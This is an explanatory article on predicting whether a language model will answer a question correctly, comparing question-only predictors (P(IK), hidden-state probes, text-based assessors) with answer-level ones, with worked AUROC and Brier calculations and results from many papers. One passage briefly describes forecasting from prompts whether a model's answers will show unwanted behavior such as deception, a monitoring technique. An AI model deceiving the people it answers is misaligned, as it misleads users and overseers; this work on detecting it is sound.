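# Predicting a language model's errors before or after it answers: how much accuracy is lost by not waiting

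## Two moments at which an error can be predicted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones. Error prediction is the task of estimating whether a particular model will get a question right, or has got it right, without access to the correct answer. A system can make this estimate after the model has read the question but before it writes anything, or after it has answered. An early prediction can save the time and computation needed to write a wrong answer. A late prediction should be more accurate, because the answer is extra evidence. The practical question is how much less accurate the early prediction is.

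### One question from start to finish

Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?", an example from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads all the tokens of the prompt (the text it receives) in one pass and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, perhaps "The", and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. Each new token therefore depends on the model's earlier output as well as on the prompt (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). For example, if the model has written "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the rest of its response depends partly on that answer.

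Most current models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. For each token the model holds one vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, and after the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. If the Connecticut prompt is ten tokens long, that model computes 360 hidden states, or 921,600 numbers, before it generates any of its answer.

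Of those 360, the ones at the last prompt token matter most for early prediction. Information flows only left to right in these models, so the hidden state at "capital" cannot reflect the word "Connecticut", which comes later. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and the model computes the first token of its answer from that position. In a chatbot, the software wraps the user's text in a template, so the last token usually belongs to the markers that open the assistant's turn and is not the question mark. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, try several of these closing tokens and keep whichever gives the best predictions.

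Before the model generates any of its answer, a question-only predictor estimates whether the model will answer correctly. An answer-level predictor estimates whether one particular answer is correct after the model has written it. If it uses hidden states, it can take them from different tokens. In *HARISSA*, a system for running small models on local hardware, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer, which they call the "answer state". They call the hidden state at the last prompt token the "prefill state". Orgad and colleagues instead use the exact answer tokens, the part of the response that can't be changed without changing whether the response is correct. For example, replacing "Hartford" with "New Haven" makes the response wrong, while rewording the remarks after it doesn't affect whether it is correct.

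The two kinds of predictor differ in whether the answer exists when the prediction is made, and neither has to use hidden states. A crude question-only predictor could count the words in the question, and an answer-level predictor could give the question and answer to a second model to grade.

### What each moment allows

A system that predicts an error before the model answers still has most of its options. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones: the system can search for documents and add them to the prompt, have the model reason at length before answering, pass the question to a larger model, or decline to answer. If the Connecticut question received a low early score, a system could consult an encyclopedia without first having the model write an unaided answer.

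Once the answer exists, the system can only withhold it, check it or redo it. Redoing it may still involve searching for sources or calling a larger model, but the system has already used computation on the first attempt and the user has already waited for it. Withholding works only if nobody has seen the answer, so it is usually not an option for a chat program that displays each word as the model produces it.

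A system can also use both moments. HARISSA uses the early estimate to decide whether a given way of answering is worth running, and the late estimate to decide whether to deliver the result, try a slower way, or hand the question to a person. Other methods decide during generation, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes these from methods that decide before or after it. Deciding during generation matters mainly for long answers, where a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it commits to an answer.

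The literature has several names for this distinction. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, distinguish pre-generation from post-generation detection of hallucinations, which are confident but false statements by a model. Chen and colleagues distinguish query-level uncertainty, written U(x), from answer-level uncertainty, written U(x, y), where x is the question and y is the answer.

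The oldest names still in common use for the two estimates are P(IK) and P(True), which come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic that studied both (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the estimated chance that the model will answer a given question correctly, made without reference to any answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model further to produce this estimate. P(True) is the probability the model gives, when asked, that a specific proposed answer is correct. In an example from *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), the question "What is the capital of France?" can only have a P(IK), while the statement "Paris is the capital of France" can have a P(True), whoever wrote it.

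### Labels and probes

To build or test either kind of predictor, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, compare each response with the known answer, and record a correctness label z, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A simple text match is often enough for short factual answers, and another language model can do the comparison when it isn't. Di Cicco, who studies programming tasks, runs the model's code against a set of tests. The labels apply only to the model that gave the responses. A larger model may correctly answer a question that a smaller one gets wrong, so a predictor trained on the larger model's labels may be misleading about the smaller one.

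How the software picks each next token affects what the label means. In greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so a question has one fixed answer and therefore one label. In sampling it draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same question can produce "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next. No single label describes such a question. What describes it is the success rate s(q), the share of the model's sampled answers to question q that are correct, which one estimates by drawing K answers and averaging their labels:

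s(q) ≈ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

Lugoloobi and colleagues draw 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only 5 from a larger one that takes a lot of compute to run. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.07 with 50 answers and about 0.22 with 5.

The greedy label and the success rate can differ widely. Suppose, treating each city name as a single token, that a model gives Hartford a probability of 30%, New Haven and Bridgeport 25% each, and Stamford 20%. Greedy decoding picks Hartford and the label is 1, yet the success rate is only 0.3. Miftakhova and Zaytsev use cases like this to argue that an early predictor should learn the error rate over sampled answers, since a greedy label doesn't show how close the model came to failing. That seems right for a system that samples, but if a system decodes greedily,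 the greedy label describes the answer its users actually get. Chen and colleagues prefer the greedy label because it takes little compute to obtain and anyone can reproduce it.

With hidden states and labels in hand, the commonest way to connect them is a probe, a small classifier that learns from hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed. The standard version is logistic regression:

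p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and b, and converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimated probability that the answer is correct. Training chooses w and b to make p high for cases with label 1 and low for cases with label 0. For Di Cicco's model, this means fitting 2,561 numbers, compared with roughly four billion in the language model itself. The probe is a question-only predictor if h comes from the last prompt token and an answer-level predictor if h comes from a token of the answer.

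A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the model uses that information. A low score on the Connecticut question is therefore no evidence that the model in some sense doubts its answer. To predict errors, the probe only needs to find a pattern that tends to accompany them.

### Scoring a predictor

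The usual measure of a predictor is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers six questions about US state capitals with greedy decoding and gets four right. Two predictors, one of each kind, score the answers as follows.

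| State | Model's answer | Label | Question-only score | Answer-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Hartford | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Oregon | Salem | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Vermont | Montpelier | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nevada | Carson City | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kentucky | Louisville | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| South Dakota | Sioux Falls | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Four correct answers and two incorrect ones make 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. The question-only predictor gave Kentucky 0.7, below Connecticut and Oregon but above Vermont and Nevada, so two of Kentucky's four pairs are in the right order. South Dakota, at 0.4, is below all four correct cases, which adds four more pairs and gives an AUROC of 6/8 = 0.75. The answer-level predictor gave Kentucky 0.6, and only Nevada scored lower, so three of Kentucky's pairs are in the right order. With South Dakota's four, the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875.

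The accuracy gap is the answer-level predictor's score minus the question-only predictor's, on the same questions, answers and labels. In this example it is 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125, all from one pair, Vermont against Kentucky. Six answers are too few for the gap to be meaningful, because a single pair can change it by 0.125. With thousands of answers, the same subtraction shows how much accuracy a system loses by predicting errors before the model answers.

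AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every question-only score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the scores would imply that the model gets about a third of such questions right, when it got two thirds. Halving the scores worsens calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions from lowest to highest into ten equal-sized groups, comparing the average prediction in each group with the share of answers that were correct, and averaging the differences.

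A predictor can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One that gave all six answers a score of 0.67 would match the model's overall accuracy almost exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on how the score is used. A system that sends the lowest-scoring fifth of questions to a larger model only needs scores that rank the questions correctly, while one that refuses every question the model is more likely to get wrong than right needs calibrated probabilities.

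## What seeing the answer can add

How much seeing the answer can improve a prediction depends on whether the question determines what the model will write. Under greedy decoding it does, because the same prompt always produces the same answer. Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt, which limits how accurate any predictor can be from the question alone.

### The limit under sampling

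Suppose a model answers the Connecticut question correctly in 30% of samples. A question-only predictor makes its estimate before the model generates any tokens, so it must assign the same probability of being correct to the runs that produce "Hartford" and the runs that produce "New Haven". The best probability it can assign is 0.3.

The Brier score shows why. It is the average of (p − z)², where z is the correctness label. Lower is better, and a predictor that always says 0.5 gets 0.25. For a question with success rate s, the label is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error is

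s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = s − 2sp + p² = s(1 − s) + (p − s)²

The last step adds and subtracts s². Averaging over questions, which E[ ] denotes, gives

Brier score = E[s(1 − s)] + E[(p − s)²]

The second term measures how far the predictor's outputs are from the true success rates, and it is zero for a predictor that always outputs s(q). The first term doesn't contain p, so no question-only predictor can reduce it. It is the variance of the label when the model answers the same question repeatedly. It is largest, at 0.25, for a question the model gets right half the time, and zero for a question it always or never gets right.

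AUROC has a similar limit. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no score has a higher AUROC than the true probability that a case is positive. If the score can use only the question, that probability is s(q).

Suppose a model answers each question once in a large set made up of three equally common kinds, on which its success rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average success rate is 0.5.

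| Kind of question | s | s(1 − s) | Share of all correct answers | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9/1.5 = 0.600 | 0.1/1.5 = 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 | 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1/1.5 = 0.067 | 0.9/1.5 = 0.600 |

The Brier floor is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.143. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25, so knowing the success rates exactly removes less than half of that error.

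For the AUROC, draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and let the predictor score each by its question's success rate:

- A correct answer to an easy question outranks wrong answers to medium and hard questions (0.333 + 0.600) and ties with wrong answers to easy ones (half of 0.067), which makes 0.967.
- A correct answer to a medium question outranks wrong answers to hard ones (0.600) and ties with those to medium ones (half of 0.333), which makes 0.767.
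- A correct answer to a hard question can only tie with wrong answers to hard ones (half of 0.600), which makes 0.300.

Weighting these by the shares of correct answers gives 0.600 × 0.967 + 0.333 × 0.767 + 0.067 × 0.300 ≈ 0.856. A perfect answer-level predictor would score 1, so the accuracy gap could be as large as 0.144 even with a flawless question-only predictor. About two thirds of that loss comes from ties between questions of the same kind. The rest comes from pairs ranked in the wrong order, such as a correct answer to a hard question paired with a wrong answer to an easy one.

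The calculation generalizes. If s and s′ are the success rates of two questions drawn at random, and m is the average success rate, then

best question-only AUROC = 1/2 + E|s − s′| / (4m(1 − m))

In the example, E|s − s′| is 0.356 and 4m(1 − m) is 1, which gives 0.856 again. The ceiling therefore depends on how widely success rates vary between questions. No question-only predictor could beat guessing if every question had a success rate of 0.5, while a perfect AUROC would be possible if half the questions had a success rate of 1 and the other half 0. The ceiling also depends on the model, the question set and the way answers are sampled, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

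Estimating the ceiling from a few samples per question can overstate it, because chance makes the success rates look more spread out than they are. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 on every question and a researcher draws five answers per question. Putting the estimated rates into the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.75, when the true value is 0.5. With 50 answers per question, the result is still about 0.58.

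### Reading the answer is not the same as using it

The limit is the most an answer-level predictor could gain. To gain anything, the predictor has to distinguish right from wrong answers to questions that are equally hard for the model, and many scores that have access to the answer do this poorly.

In a simple example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers two questions ten times each, with nine correct answers to the first and one to the second. A score that gives 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second has an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty answers, but 0.5 within each question. A high pooled AUROC is therefore no evidence that a predictor uses any information from the answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which uses confidence scores to weight votes among several sampled answers,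 calls the ability to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question within-question discrimination. A score that is the same for every answer to a question can't help weight the votes, however well it ranks questions.

Zhou and colleagues then tested scores based on token-level certainty, which measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, over the complete response. They used five reasoning models, four versions of the score, and three sets of mathematics and science questions. In all twenty combinations of model and score, certainty was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at identifying the correct responses to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, certainty was close to chance at identifying correct responses to the same question. The comparison somewhat favors the question-level task,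 because averaging certainty over all the responses to a question reduces noise. Even so, although these scores are computed from the finished response, they seem to reflect mostly information about the question.

Comparing only attempts at equally difficult questions is a fairer test of what the answer adds. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) makes this comparison for a method that estimates confidence from records of a model's earlier attempts. With difficulty held constant, the method still distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones, and its AUROC was 0.05 higher than that of the model's stated confidence.

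### Greedy decoding has no such limit

If the arithmetic is the same on every run, greedy decoding gives each question a success rate of 0 or 1, so s(1 − s) is always zero and the best possible AUROC is 1. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) note in *No Answer Needed* that sampling leaves randomness in the label that no classifier can predict, but that their experiments with question-only probes avoid this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero.

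The hidden state at the last prompt token almost never loses any of the question, even though it uses only a few thousand numbers to represent a prompt that may run to many pages. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard transformers with randomly initialized weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different final hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. The proof doesn't cover models with coarsely rounded weights, a common way to save memory, but it gives no reason to expect much loss there either.

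So in principle a question-only predictor could work out the prompt from that one hidden state, run a copy of the model, and read the answer. This would be pointless in practice, since an early prediction is supposed to save that work. But it shows that under greedy decoding the hidden state already contains enough information to determine the answer. The accuracy gap must therefore come from computation the model hasn't done yet, or from results that are already in the hidden state in a form the predictor can't read.

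Ordinary information theory doesn't describe this well, because it ignores how much computation is needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message, which contains the enemy's plans in the standard sense but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. The paper instead defines information relative to a family of predictors, as how much the family's best predictions improve when the data is available. On this definition, computation can "create usable information", as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) says in slightly different terms that processing an input adds nothing new but can make what is there easier to use.

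Generating an answer can make an error easier for a probe to detect. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem in twelve steps and makes a mistake at the ninth. The mistake follows from the prompt and the model's weights, but a linear probe at the last prompt token would have to predict it from a single weighted sum of that token's activations. Once the model has written the ninth step, the wrong number is in the text and affects every later hidden state.

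At the other extreme, some questions leave the model with hardly any computation to do after it reads the prompt. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, trained probes on multiple-choice questions, using hidden states from before and after the model generated one token. The later probe's AUROC was higher by only 0.005 on average for models trained to follow instructions, and by 0.030 for base models, which lack that training. An instruction-tuned model usually gives its choice immediately, so the hidden state at the last prompt token already contains nearly everything that determines it. The early probes were still far from perfect, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.87 for the instruction-tuned models. They mostly lacked information about whether the choice was right, which the chosen letter doesn't provide.

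A ceiling of 1 also doesn't make the greedy label easy to predict. In another example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and at the first step the model gives a total probability of 0.50 to tokens that could begin it. That total is split among several spellings, and the most likely, "Saint", gets 0.24. Greedy decoding instead picks "Mos", which begins a wrong answer and gets 0.31. To predict this error, a probe would have to detect how the probability is divided among spellings, a much finer detail than whether the model tends towards the right answer.

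Lugoloobi and colleagues report that greedy success is generally easier to predict than success by majority vote over five sampled answers, and suggest that this is because the greedy label is less noisy. But their results on mathematics are mixed. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority votes with one model, 0.79 and 0.80 with a second, and 0.68 and 0.85 with a third.

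### Why the gap is partly a fact about the probe

If the information is present but hard to extract, the measured gap should depend on the probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried two kinds of question-only probe on GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting: the usual linear probe and a small neural network, which can combine the entries of the hidden state non-linearly. The linear probe predicted majority-vote success with an AUROC of 0.64, and the network with 0.76. The model, questions and labels were the same, so an answer-level predictor's measured advantage would be 0.12 larger against the linear probe than against the network. A more flexible probe isn't always better. On programming questions with a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe reached 0.91 and the network only 0.56, perhaps because the network had too few examples to learn from.

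The amount of training data matters too. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained predictors to forecast a model's hidden states during its answer from its hidden states on the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B answered each chat prompt four times, and the predictors' target was the average hidden state over all the tokens in those answers. With few training prompts, a linear predictor using only the last prompt token's state did best, but it soon stopped improving as prompts were added. With 500,000 prompts, it explained 78% of the variation in the targets between prompts. A neural network given the same state explained 84%, and one given the states of all the prompt tokens explained 88%.

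They then used these forecasts to predict whether an answer would show unwanted behavior such as deception. One method applied a probe directly to the prompt's hidden states and gave all four answers the same score. The other used the neural network to forecast the average answer state, then scored the forecast with a probe trained on real answers. The second method did better in all four groups of behaviors, though some of the gains were small. Both methods had only the prompt as input, so the improvement must come from the extra processing or from what the network had learned from other prompts. The same could well be true of errors, though the labels here were for behavior rather than correctness.

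A gap measured under greedy decoding could therefore narrow with a better question-only predictor or widen with a better answer-level one. Under sampling, a better question-only predictor can also close part of the gap, but s(q) limits how well any such predictor can do.

### Is the last prompt token "inherently inaccurate"?

Orgad and colleagues call predicting errors from the last prompt token "inherently inaccurate", both because the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at that token can't reflect the response, and because sampled answers to the same question can differ in correctness.

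The second reason restates the s(1 − s) argument in words, and it is correct when answers are sampled. How much it matters depends on the questions. If a model gets nearly every question either almost always right or almost always wrong, using a single score per question loses very little accuracy.

The objection fails in principle under greedy decoding, because the response follows from the prompt and a predictor that sees only the prompt can in theory account for it. Orgad and colleagues decode greedily in their error-detection experiments, so variation between samples can't explain why their probes do better at the exact answer tokens. They also find a strong signal of correctness immediately after the prompt, which they interpret as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. "Inherently" is therefore too strong, and their objection is better read as a practical one,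 that a linear probe at this token misses a lot that is easy to read from later tokens.

### Ranking several answers to the same question

Question-only scores can't be used to choose among different answers to the same question, whatever the decoding method. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied how well hidden states support this choice, using about 1,700 factual questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question. A separate language model compared these answers with the known one. The researchers added the known answer to the list if the model had never produced it, which happened for 64% of questions.

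Their measure, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score. It is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question, except that ties count as failures. A question-only score gives every answer the same value, so its K is 0, but it would be 0.5 if ties counted as half.

Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe, applied to the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer, with three scores based on the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. Its relative advantage over the best of the other scores was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question,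 the advantage was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge, because the hidden states rank the answers better than the output-based scores do. All four scores use the answer, so these percentages don't measure the accuracy gap between early and late prediction.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. "Volvo" got 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The probe scored both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, for a K of 1, while P(True) ordered five of the eight pairs correctly. But the probe's scores were low, at 0.47 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.08 for "Volvo", so a system that rejected every answer scoring below 0.5 would have rejected both. Most error prediction needs scores that are comparable between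 questions, and ranking answers well within a question doesn't guarantee that.

Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have given 44.3%, so the probe achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain.

How Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe also matters for measuring the accuracy gap. In the usual training data, most correct answers come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so a probe may learn to recognize the kind of question and largely ignore the answer. To avoid this, they used only questions the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They didn't test whether the usual method does worse. If it does teach the probe to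 rely on the question, an answer-level probe trained that way is partly a question-only predictor, and its accuracy advantage over an actual question-only predictor will look smaller than it could be.

For 56% of these questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the model's success rate on them is zero or very close to it. A question-only predictor that recognized these questions could reject every answer without seeing it, and even a perfect answer-level predictor would have added little.

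## Building a predictor that reads only the question

To build a question-only predictor, researchers usually record how a model does on a few thousand questions and train a probe to recognize the ones it gets wrong. How they do this affects how well the probe works on other kinds of questions.

### The procedure

The first step is to collect questions, including a fair number the model gets right and a fair number it gets wrong, because the probe learns from the contrast. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models had middling accuracy. They avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess gives a correct label to a question the model can't answer. Faulty answer keys also produce wrong labels. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that lists only physics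 as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer counts as an error. A probe trained on such labels may just learn which topics have incomplete keys.

The model then answers every question, and software grades the answers. Including a few sample questions and answers in the prompt helps keep the output in a format the software can read. One answer per question is enough if the system decodes greedily, but a system that samples needs several to estimate s(q). The prompt and decoding settings should match those of the final system, since both affect which questions the model gets right.

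While the model reads each prompt, software saves the hidden state at the last prompt token. Saving it for every layer takes little storage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each question produces 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers, so 10,000 questions would take up a little over a gigabyte at two bytes per number.

The researcher next chooses a layer and a token, using validation questions that are separate from the test questions. A model with 36 layers and five candidate tokens allows 180 probes. If the researcher picked the best one on the test questions, its score would be too high, because part of its lead would be luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation. They train the probe on four fifths of the training questions, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used once for scoring. Moreno Cencerrado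 and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions just for choosing the layer. Early layers predicted poorly, and performance leveled off around the middle of each network. The best layer was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so a logistic regression trained on only a few hundred questions can match the training labels perfectly by fitting chance patterns. Penalizing large weights reduces this problem, as does shortening the vectors before training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shortens them to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. It computes these directions from the training questions alone, so that no information about the test questions leaks into the probe.

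The last step is calibration. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a raw score r into a probability σ(ar + c), where a and c are fitted to the labels of held-out questions. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged if a is positive.

### The original P(IK) classifier

Kadavath and colleagues used a heavier method in 2022, on models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, which means drawing from the model's probabilities without adjusting them. If 20 were correct, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The usual training loss for the 30 copies together is

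−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The copies therefore teach the classifier to output the success rate, even though each label is only a yes or a no.

To produce p, they added an output head to the language model, a small set of weights that turns the final hidden state at the last token into a single score. They then trained the head and the whole model together. This makes the predictor far more flexible than a probe, but the altered model may no longer answer questions as the original did, so a system would probably have to keep both models.

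They trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter classifier only on trivia questions, and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. They tested both versions on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that neither was trained on.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
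|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, perhaps because their difficulty depends largely on the size of the numbers. It did much worse on LAMBADA and Python. Training on all four tasks improved its results on every task, including GSM8K, which was not in the training set, so varied training data seems to help the classifier on new tasks.

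These AUROCs are not comparable with those for single answers. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as positive if its success rate was above 0.5, so randomness in individual answers didn't limit the score. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a predictor that knew every success rate would have an AUROC of 1 on this measure but only 0.856 on single answers.

The classifier also responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained on questions without source material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised the score, even when they were incorrect, but correct hints raised it more. A system could therefore recompute the score after searching for documents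 to check whether the search had helped.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

More recent work gets P(IK) from a probe instead. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per question from each of eight models. They then trained a logistic probe on the last layer's hidden state to predict the share of correct answers, using between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task. When they disabled or restored parts of the language models, the changes that affected accuracy largely affected the probe's output too. This suggests that, for factual recall at least, the probe detects traces of the computation that produces the answer, which could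 explain why such a simple method does well on these questions.

### A probe made from two averages

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler probe than logistic regression. They average the hidden states for the questions a model answered correctly, which gives μ_true, and do the same for the questions it got wrong, which gives μ_false. The probe's direction is the difference between the averages, and a new hidden state h gets a score according to how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint μ:

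w = μ_true − μ_false

μ = (μ_true + μ_false) / 2

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second entry has no effect because the two averages agree on it. The score is a distance and not a probability, so it would still need calibrating.

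They tested the probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all decoding greedily. They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on held-out TriviaQA questions, GSM8K, and questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medals and simple arithmetic. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models. Its last three columns are for predictors that don't use hidden states.

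| Test questions | Difference of means | Logistic regression on question text | Boosted trees on question text | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

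The direction learned from trivia transferred well to cities, birth years and arithmetic, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. About 160 training questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 matched the full set of 48,540. Directions learned from the narrower datasets transferred less reliably, and most were unrelated to each other, which suggests that they partly reflected quirks of each dataset.

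On GSM8K the AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models, and choosing the best layer for that dataset raised it to 0.678 at most. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions in the hidden states. But the trivia direction worked well on simple arithmetic, so numbers alone can't explain the poor result on GSM8K. The number of steps seems a more likely explanation. The example answers in their GSM8K prompt contained only a final number, and the models solved just 11% to 44% of the problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning, as most now do on such problems.

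Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply tended to have the lowest scores, below those the model answered incorrectly. For one model, the highest-scoring questions among those it answered correctly were about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which almost any language model would get right.

### Predicting from the text of the question

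An assessor is a separate classifier trained on the text of questions and a record of which ones the model got right. It works for commercial models whose hidden states are not public, and it can run before the model receives the question.

Assessors differ mainly in how they represent the text. *PredictaBoard* (2025) provides 492 baseline assessors, one for each combination of 41 language models, three classifiers and four ways of turning text into numbers. Those four range from counts of short word sequences to embeddings, which are vectors that capture roughly what a text is about. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares three designs. One uses ratings of each question on 18 kinds of demand, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Another averages the embeddings of the question's words, and the third fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B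 on the raw text.

The two text columns in the table above show results for assessors that use an OpenAI embedding model, one with logistic regression and the other with boosted trees. On TriviaQA, the dataset they were trained on, the boosted trees beat the hidden-state probe for all six language models, and logistic regression beat it for five. The probe did better on most of the other datasets. On arithmetic, the assessors scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank problems the model got wrong above those it got right.

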